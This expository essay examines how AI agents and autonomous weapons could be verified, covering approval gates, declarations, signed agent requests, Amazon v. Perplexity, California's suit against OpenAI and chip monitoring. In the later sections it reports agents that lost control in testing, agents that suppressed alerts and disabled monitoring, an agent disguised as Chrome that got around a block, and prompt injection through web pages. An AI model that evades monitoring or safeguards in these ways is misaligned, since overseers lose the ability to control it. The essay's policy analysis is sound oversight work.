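### What to deposit for a commercial agent

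An agent's approval gate has an easier task than a drone's because it doesn't need a neural network to identify the target. If a clerk approves a refund of $620 to a certain account, the gate can compare the amount and account number with those in the command sent to the payment system.

Errors that depend on timing, called race conditions, can still cause trouble. For example, an agent might change the amount after the clerk has approved it but before the money moves. Tolmach and Klaus report that the head of Claude Code had a model translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into a formal language, and obtained 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions. They add that an AI's translation may leave things out, so a proof about the translation may not hold for the toolkit.

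Frequent updates make it impractical to deposit a whole agent. Developers may release several versions a week, and each has a new hash even if the only change is a corrected spelling mistake. A regulator would therefore learn very little from a mismatch, and an archive of every version would mostly go unread. If the gate is a separate program, it may need to change only a few times a year, and developers could supply a new proof with each version. Meta's Sentinel already runs apart from the agent it checks, but it is itself an AI agent, so a provable rule for payments would have to run in a simpler program behind it.

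The sealed copy must include the settings, because a hash of Claude Code's program alone would be the same whether it was set to ask for approval before every command or before none. On a provider's servers, attestation could cover the program and its default permissions, while the provider's records show what each customer changed.

When a business writes its own scaffold, the model provider's deposit doesn't contain the gate. A regulator could certify a standard gate for businesses to install, but a business could still send payments by another route. For payments, a gate at the bank is therefore a better candidate for deposit and proof, because the business can't remove it.

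The model's weights are poorly suited to escrow. Nobody could tell by reading them whether the agent waits for consent, and anyone who stole the deposited copy could run the model. A hash is enough to show that the provider hasn't replaced the model. The provider should still keep old weights for a while, because investigators may want to rerun the same model after an incident.

The gate is therefore the part most worth depositing, along with its settings, its proof and the tools needed to rebuild it. This applies to both large drones and agents, but an agent's provider or bank can also run the gate on hardware that the user doesn't control. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can delete the gate, and the deposited copy would show only what they were supposed to run.

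## What is a declaration of intended use worth?

A state that deposits a copy of a drone's software is in effect promising that the drone runs it. Owners can also promise in plain words that a drone never attacks without an order, or that an agent never refunds more than $500 without a clerk's approval. A written statement costs almost nothing and reveals few secrets, so negotiators are more likely to get one than an inspection. But owners who break the rules can sign one as easily as owners who follow them.

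### What an owner can declare

An owner can declare what a system is, what it is for, who answers for it, and how much it may do alone.

| Subject | Armed drone | Refund agent | Evidence that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A quadcopter with a camera, a warhead and a radio link | A certain model with access to the shop's orders and payments | Inspection, or a hash of the software |
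| What it is for | Attacking vehicles near the front | Settling customers' complaints | Where the owner uses it, and how many it has |
| Who answers for it | A unit and its commander | The shop, and the company that supplied the agent | Registers, contracts and signatures |
| How much it may do alone | Steering to a target that a pilot has chosen | Refunds of up to $500 | Sealed recordings or activity logs |

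A true statement about one of these subjects gives little information about the others. A drone meant for attacking tanks may or may not wait for a pilot, and a shop can accept full responsibility for an agent that never consults anyone. A limit on autonomy depends mainly on the last row, which owners declare least often.

### What armies already tell each other

Altmann uses conventional arms control in Europe as a model for exchanging data about weapons. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Every year each party reported how many it had and which units held them, and inspectors visited bases to count them. If a report listed 31 tanks at a base and the inspectors found 40, they knew something was wrong.

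The CFE Treaty also covered armoured vehicles that had the same chassis as a troop carrier but no room for an infantry squad. The parties listed these "look-alikes" separately, and anyone who looked inside could see whether a squad would fit. A remotely operated drone could be a look-alike of an autonomous one, but an inspector who opened both would find the same parts.

A second arrangement, the Vienna Document, covers military activities as well as equipment. Under its current version, from 2011, European and North American states are expected to announce exercises of 9,000 troops or more at least 42 days ahead. A state that notices unusual movements can demand an explanation. Ukraine did so in February 2022, when Russian troops were gathering near its border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure could not stop the attack, but Russia's silence was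 informative because a state that was only holding exercises could have answered easily.

Neither arrangement is working well. Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it. Both arrangements cover what weapons are, where they are and what the troops are doing, so a version for autonomous weapons would need an extra column for the functions that each model can perform without an operator. Navies could readily fill it in for Phalanx, since its automatic mode is public knowledge. The column would be much less reliable for a drone whose owner wants rivals to underestimate it.

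Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a formal declaration of intended use for autonomous weapons. The closest measure is the voluntary exchange of legal weapons reviews. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers have to consider how the army expects to use the weapon, so their file already contains something like a declaration of intended use. But the protocol doesn't require states to show the file to anyone, and the December draft in Geneva only invites them to share their review practices, which they could do without naming any weapon.

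The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is broader but no easier to check. Governments that endorse it agree to design military AI for explicit, well-defined uses, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and to keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. They also agree to release "appropriate" information about how they do this, and each government decides what is appropriate. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed from November 2023 left this out. Nearly 60 states had joined by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and no organisation checks whether the states that endorse it follow it.

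Some confidence-building proposals concern behaviour that a rival can see. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. As with the rules for uncrewed naval vessels that Lamberth and Scharre considered, foreign crews could see whether a navy followed the agreement, but not whether a person was steering the vessel.

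### When lying is too expensive

Whether a declaration is informative depends on who would be willing to make it. By Bayes' theorem, the statement "our drones wait for an order" leaves the odds of a violation unchanged if violators would make it as readily as honest states. If every honest state would make it but only half of the violators would, the odds of a violation fall by half. A vague promise to use AI responsibly doesn't deter violators, because a state can make it whatever its drones do. A promise that no drone of a certain model will attack without a fresh order is riskier for them, because it could turn out to be false.

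A violator that weighs costs and benefits will hold back only if it expects to lose more by lying than it gains. If G is the gain from an undetected lie, p the chance of detection and F the penalty, the condition is

p × F > G

With a gain of 10 and a 5 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 200, or twenty times the gain, to deter a lie. (If the liar also forfeits the gain when caught, the threshold is 190.) At a 50 percent chance of detection, any penalty above 20 is enough. The chance of being caught also grows over time. A liar who runs an independent 5 percent risk every year has about a 40 percent chance of being caught within ten years, so if the gain over the whole decade is still 10, a penalty of 25 is enough.

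For autonomous weapons, the chance of detecting a setting that inspectors can't see may be closer to one in a thousand, and the penalty would then have to exceed 10,000. No court can impose such a penalty on a major power. The formula also assumes that detection leads to punishment, but Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration went uncorrected for years even though inspectors suspected it was false.

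Even a false declaration can be useful, because it commits the owner to a claim that later evidence may contradict. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outward. They could build satellite-tracking radars elsewhere. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, but its location and orientation suited early warning much better. In 1989 the government admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and later dismantled it.

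The Molniya drones without antennas that Ukrainian experts examined after the attack in Zaporizhzhia show how a declaration might help expose autonomous weapons. The missing antennas were suspicious, but Russia had not broken a promise, because it had never declared how the drones worked. If it had registered the Molniya as a remotely operated weapon, the lack of an antenna would have been enough to contradict the declaration, and investigators would not have needed to read the code. The owner of a commercial agent takes a similar risk by declaring how it will be used. A shop that issues refunds without a clerk may be doing nothing wrong, but if it has promised customers that a person reviews every large refund, its logs could be used to show that it deceived them.

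### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a declaration of purpose has legal weight because a system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales statements all count as evidence of that intent. A company therefore can't write "not for recruitment" in the manual while advertising the same agent to employers as a way to rank applicants.

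Under the EU AI Act, customers can't ignore the purpose either. A business that uses an agent sold for answering customers' questions to decide who gets a loan takes over the legal duties of a provider. The provider of a high-risk system must also sign a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and must describe the human oversight measures in the instructions. The Act thus requires all four kinds of declaration, though these duties are not yet in force.

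The penalties look modest when put into the inequality. A company that gives authorities misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With a 5 percent chance of detection, a €7.5 million fine deters only lies worth less than €375,000. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €100 million, which at the same odds deters lies worth up to €5 million. Other breaches carry higher fines, and a scandal may cost more than the fine, so the real deterrent is probably stronger.

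A declaration of intended purpose works best for specialised products. A general agent such as Muse or a Dot can read mail, plan a holiday and buy shoes, so its provider can truthfully describe its purpose as helping the user with nearly anything. Almost no conduct would contradict that description. A useful declaration for these agents has to specify what the agent may do without asking.

### Signed requests and autonomy certificates

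Purpose is a matter between the provider, its customers and the authorities, but an agent also visits websites whose owners know nothing about it. Browsers identify themselves to a site with a line of text called the User-Agent header, and anyone can put any name in it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla engineer, points out that Chrome's header also contains the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari, because websites used to withhold features from browsers they didn't recognise. Vivaldi and Brave often present themselves as Chrome for similar reasons.

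Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers partly so that a shop or bank would know when it was dealing with an agent and whom to contact if something went wrong. An identifier that anyone can copy is of limited use for this. Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, prevents copying with a digital signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes on its own website.
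2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting, the current time and an expiry time. It adds the address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid or has expired, the site doesn't treat the request as coming from that operator.

Someone who intercepts a signed request to one shop can't reuse the signature at another, because the operator's signature covers the shop's name. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Amazon introduced the method for agents that customers run on its cloud.

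Such a signature shows who is responsible for the agent, but not whether the user approved a purchase. An operator could add "a human approved this" to the signed text, but the signature would prove only that the operator made that claim.

Feng and colleagues propose that a developer submit evidence about how an agent behaves to an independent body. If the body finds the evidence convincing, it issues an "autonomy certificate" that states the highest of their five levels, from operator to observer, at which the agent may operate. The certificate applies to a particular technical specification, including the model and tools, and to a particular environment. A developer that connects several agents could use the certificates to decide which need closer supervision.

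A certificate is more informative than the developer's word because a certifier that approves false claims risks its reputation. But Feng and colleagues' scheme has the same difficulty with updates as code escrow, because a new tool can make an agent more autonomous and would require a new certificate. A certificate also sets only a maximum level of autonomy, so it can rule out an agent that works entirely alone but not a user who approves everything without reading it.

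Developers declare much less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and nothing about tests by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 agents they placed at the highest levels of autonomy, four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no statement about whether the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. The index covers only what developers publish, so some have presumably run tests they don't mention, but a shop or regulator can't rely on an unpublished test.

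### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, is partly about whether the maker of an agent has to identify it. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant that can shop for its user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, while the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

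Amazon gave its version of events in an October 2025 letter from its lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon noticed Comet in its store that August and asked Perplexity to identify the agent, as Amazon's conditions of use require. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The letter says that Comet was disguised as Google Chrome throughout. Amazon argued that it needs to recognise agents to protect customers' accounts, because criminals can trick an agent with instructions hidden in a web page. It also complained that Comet worsened the shopping experience, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

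Perplexity replied that an assistant has the same permissions as the person it works for, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* quotes a court filing in which Perplexity compared Comet to Safari, arguing that when someone visits Amazon with Safari, nobody would claim that Apple has visited Amazon. It added that Amazon had shown no lost sales or dissatisfied customers from the eight months in which Comet operated freely.

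Educated Guesswork mostly sides with Perplexity. Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, and an agent can ignore them, so Amazon's interests differ from its customers'. If a shop could dictate which software its visitors use, it could presumably forbid ad blockers too. The security argument is stronger, since nobody knows how to prevent such tricks reliably. But browsers have always had security flaws, and according to the essay, this risk alone probably doesn't explain the lawsuit.

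Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, largely under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals soon put the order on hold (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*) and threw it out on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary users who shop with an AI browser (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)).

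The ruling doesn't settle whether agents must identify themselves. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, since Amazon might be able to sue them if they are the ones who access the site.

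On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation concerns a statement that is allegedly inconsistent with Perplexity's own servers. The judges' reasoning depended on how those servers work, so the accusation could matter if Amazon proves it.

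Amazon had also just blocked Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it can't see passwords. The Comet ruling may not help Meta much, because Muse runs in the cloud, not on the user's computer. Ropes & Gray expects that courts could judge an agent differently if it contacts a shop's servers directly.

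### Agents that stay unsigned

Perplexity had little reason to identify Comet voluntarily. Amazon had told it before the release that its AI products would not be authorised in the store, so an honest declaration would have led to a block, as getting caught did. In terms of the inequality, the penalty for hiding was hardly worse than the consequence of declaring honestly, at least until Amazon went to court. Web Bot Auth wouldn't have changed this, because Perplexity could have left its requests unsigned.

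Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits, 900 from people and 100 from agents, and 60 of the agents sign their requests. The shop can identify those 60 with near certainty. Of the 940 unsigned visits, 40 (about 4 percent) come from agents, but the shop can't tell which ones from signatures alone. Blocking every unsigned visit would turn away 900 people to stop 40 agents. Blocking the 60 signed agents instead would give their operators a good reason to stop signing.

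A shop can encourage signing by treating signed agents better, for example by sparing them CAPTCHAs. This should work for operators that want a lasting relationship with the shop. To detect other operators' agents, the shop has to look for other clues, such as how fast a visitor clicks. Amazon evidently had such clues, since it recognised both Comet and Muse even though, by Amazon's account, neither identified itself. But an update to the agent can remove these clues, as Amazon says happened with Comet.

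Shops could also require every visitor's device to attest that it is running approved software. Educated Guesswork objects that sites could then prevent people from running software of their choice. The attestation would also cover only the browser. Someone could use an open-weight model on a second computer to read the screen through a camera and operate the mouse and keyboard, and the shop would still receive a valid attestation from an ordinary browser.

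## Are companies easier to check than states?

Companies look easier to check than states. A shop can turn away an unidentified agent but can't make the agent's owner hand over records. A government can, if the owner does business on its territory. No treaty body has that power over a state, which can refuse inspectors or never sign the treaty. How much easier companies are to check depends on why states refuse.

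### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. The problem is worse when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability) and when the technology is widely used in both military and civilian life (high integration).

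In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period the project costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, monitoring detects it with probability τ. A cheat loses the benefits of the agreement if the other side detects the project, or if it succeeds, because the model assumes that a finished weapon becomes public. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter cheating if

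[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is what the cheat gains from the weapon compared with being caught. With invented values of λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 50, the right side is 4, so τ must be at least one third.

The model also has an upper limit on openness. If inspections reveal too much, the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement, so the other state won't let the inspectors in. If the safe limit in this example is τ = 0.6, any level of monitoring between one third and 0.6 can support an agreement. If the limit is 0.2, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would gain from one.

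Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it looked guilty because it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. It thought the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers still limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

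In the model, if monitoring gave the watcher no military advantage, the upper limit would disappear, and some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

### What a company has to fear

Coe and Vaynman, who wrote about states, note that inspections pose few security risks when the sites belong to civilian firms with no role in security. A regulator that reads a shop's refund log doesn't compete with the shop, and American law lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request public records. The regulator also doesn't need the shop's consent. The shop can escape inspection only by leaving the market, which usually costs more than the inspection would.

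Companies still have adversaries, such as rivals, hackers and people who want to sue them. The regulator may become one too, because it can use what it learns as evidence against them in court. Even a company with no unapproved agents may therefore disclose as little as the law allows, much as Iraq hid details of weapons programmes it had already ended.

The comparison with civilian firms also fails when a company supplies an army. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies, not governments, are driving the development of AI, and that defence contractors have partnered with several prominent AI companies. A domestic regulator with security clearance could still inspect such a company, but a foreign inspector would probably be turned away, as at a military base.

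### What a government can demand at home

Investigators can subpoena records, and a court can punish a company that withholds them. American bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks throughout the year. Where a business needs a licence, as Nevada's casinos do, the regulator can close it for refusing an inspection.

Employees are another source of evidence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An engineer who knows that an approval gate is fake could earn a reward by reporting it, whereas an officer who tells foreign inspectors about a secret weapon may go to prison for treason. Companies can also face large penalties for cheating. Volkswagen's deception over emissions cost it more than €30 billion in fines, refunds and settlements.

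Few of these powers currently cover whether an agent waits for consent, because most commercial agents have no legal duty to wait. In September 2025, California passed a law that protects employees who report serious dangers at large AI developers and gives the developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. But losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified on that ground.

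US states could also lose some of their power to regulate AI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter in which 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state laws on the risks of AI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than AI agents.

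During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Still, states rarely admit to inspectors that they have had three times as many incidents as they announced.

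Bonta wanted much more information from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. The complaint includes the number 80, which OpenAI itself supplied, and other companies may conclude that they should volunteer less.

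No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

The penalty is $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a court order requiring it to change its practices. The order could matter most because it might prevent the next attack, while the rest of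 the suit addresses harm already done.

A company that hands over all its records may still not know what its agents did, and a subpoena can't recover records that an agent prevented the company from making. METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

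### Where a rule could be applied

A regulator can't visit millions of businesses, but most of their agents depend on far fewer companies. The most useful of these is the model's provider when it also runs the approval gate. A regulator could require the provider to keep the gate on for certain actions and report how many customers have turned it off. But when the customer writes the scaffold, the provider sees only requests to the model.

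Cloud companies know who rents their computers and can close an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large models. Such a rule would help investigators find an agent's owner, but the cloud company still wouldn't know whether a clerk approved a refund the agent issued. It could look inside the customer's programs, but customers encrypt their data partly to prevent that.

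Apple and Google could refuse to distribute phone apps for agents that lack an approval gate. Millions of users would notice, but anyone could avoid the restriction by opening the same agent in a browser.

Payment services are better placed because they control the payment. European law already requires banks to authenticate customers with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, for most online payments that the customers initiate. It makes exceptions for small amounts and for payments that a merchant collects under a standing agreement. An owner who signs a broad agreement could let an agent order goods for months without authenticating again, so a rule on consent would have to narrow the exception for standing agreements. Payment checks also wouldn't cover an agent that deletes files or sends insulting emails.

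Data centres are the hardest of these points to hide because they are large and use a great deal of power. Much of the research on verifying AI agreements therefore concentrates on them.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues ask how states could check each other's large AI systems without stealing models, data or code. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state that evades one may still be caught by another.

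| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but hard technical problems remain and states may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers repeat some of the declared work, and sensors show whether it accounts for all the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems, and someone has to build the sensors |
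| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready to use, but a few loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, but some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | States already do this, but others can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think the layers could eventually give states confidence in each other's compliance. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the devices haven't been built or seriously tested. Until that changes, they expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers.

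Working layers could verify a lot about mass deployment. Suppose a treaty allowed companies to release a model widely only after tests showed that it doesn't try to bypass an approval gate. Inspectors could check that the model serving millions of people was the one that passed. But the gate is usually a small program on an ordinary processor, often on a customer's server. Monitoring the AI chips would show which model proposed a refund, but not whether a clerk approved it.

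Baker and colleagues limited the proposal to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller users. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared work accounts for 6.5 million and inspectors estimate 7.1 million from power meters, they can ask about the other 600,000. A business that runs its agents on eight chips all month uses 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08 percent of the data centre's total. Inspectors could miss that use inside the data centre if their measurements were off by 1 percent, and they would have no meter on the business's own premises.

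### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better sensors may not produce more agreements. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare any AI training run above a certain size and see records of each other's chip use. With good AI analysis, a rival could combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and power consumption to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments or how fast the country could mobilise its chips. It could also store the data and learn more from them later.

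Daley expects this to set off a cycle. The inspected country fears what its data will reveal, so it provides less. The other country is then less sure of compliance, and opponents of the deal use the doubt to demand more inspections, which makes the inspected country more fearful.

Coe and Vaynman's two limits show how this could happen. Suppose inspectors need ten kinds of data to verify a deal, and the inspected country can safely release twelve. Better software cuts the number inspectors need to five, but it also extracts so many secrets from each kind that the country will now release only four. The deal is no longer possible, even though the monitoring has improved.

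Daley's main historical example supports only part of this. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. The episode suggests that governments make a political decision about how much doubt to accept, but not that better seismographs would have hurt the talks. Coe and Vaynman found that SALT I became possible partly because the two powers had got better at monitoring each other from outside. Daley's cycle is most plausible when the monitor needs data that only the owner can supply.

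His remedy is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected side verify what inspectors collected and kept. This is easier for a payment rule than for a training run, because an auditor needs little more than the amounts and the signed approvals to check payments. A company also can't end the cycle by withdrawing, though it can repeat to judges and legislators the argument that inspections are too intrusive.

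### Agents outside the rule

Anyone can avoid a provider's approval gate by switching to an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a business that switches doesn't give up much. But large models need expensive hardware, which many businesses would rent from a cloud company, and governments can regulate cloud companies.

An agent can also run on a server in another country, where a subpoena has no force. The government could tell domestic banks to refuse its payments, but it would have little power over what the agent reads or writes.

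Even within one country, the number of businesses makes checking difficult. If a regulator audits 1,000 out of a million each year, each business has a one in a thousand chance of being audited, so only an enormous fine would deter cheating. Auditing a dozen providers is far more practical, but the providers don't see every gate.

Companies can also influence the rules. Baker and colleagues cite reports that technology lobbyists told Congress that strict safety rules would give America's lead in AI to China, and that leading AI companies suppressed whistleblowers. A sufficiently powerful company may come close to writing its own law, much as states write the treaties that bind them. A company can also call its scaffold a trade secret, which is a reason to limit who sees the code but a weak reason to withhold it from a regulator legally bound to keep it confidential.

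The best reply to all this is that a rule can do a lot of good without covering everyone. Suppose agents make 1,000 harmful payments a day, 950 of them through regulated companies, and a mandatory approval step stops 80 percent of those 950. The rule then prevents 760 harmful payments a day. If the owners of the agents making 200 of the 950 payments switched to unregulated systems, it would still prevent 600.

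This reasoning works when the harm is the sum of many small mistakes, but it works badly for autonomous weapons. An army could put all its violations into the 5 percent of drones that nobody checks, and its enemy would have to plan for those drones. Agents that can break into computer systems are closer to the weapons case, because one group running a few hundred of them outside the rule could do more damage than a million careless shops.

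### When the customer is the Pentagon

Sometimes a company has to check a state. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

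Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes its timeline of the dispute from a court opinion. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

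Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

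Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

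OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and that it can "independently verify" this. Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates the safety software, and employees with security clearance help supervise their use. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't provide.

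The argument is fairly strong for a small drone under jamming, because the drone can't reach a distant server. It is weaker for a drone with a working link, which could send images to a program at a base. The program would use the cloud model to pick a target and then send back an order to fire. Ford's weapon that gets permission from another algorithm would work in much the same way. The military could also use a model to compile target lists days before anyone launches a drone.

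OpenAI would see the images and the model's answer, and its filters might block an obvious request for targets. But if the military's own software handles the next step, the server logs may look the same whether an officer studies the answer for an hour or a program forwards it at once. Similarly, a provider may be unable to tell whether a person reviews the refunds that a business issues through its own software. Employees with security clearances might learn more if the department lets them see how the answers are used.

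The contract is also looser than OpenAI's stated limit. It allows all lawful uses and bars using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't prohibit weapons that select their own targets. OpenAI says its contract locks in the current rules even if the government later changes them, but the passage it published gives a date only for the directive, in a sentence about testing.

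OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a violation. Its employees with security clearances probably couldn't tell the public why, and the department could turn to another supplier. OpenAI would also have to consider how the department treated Anthropic.
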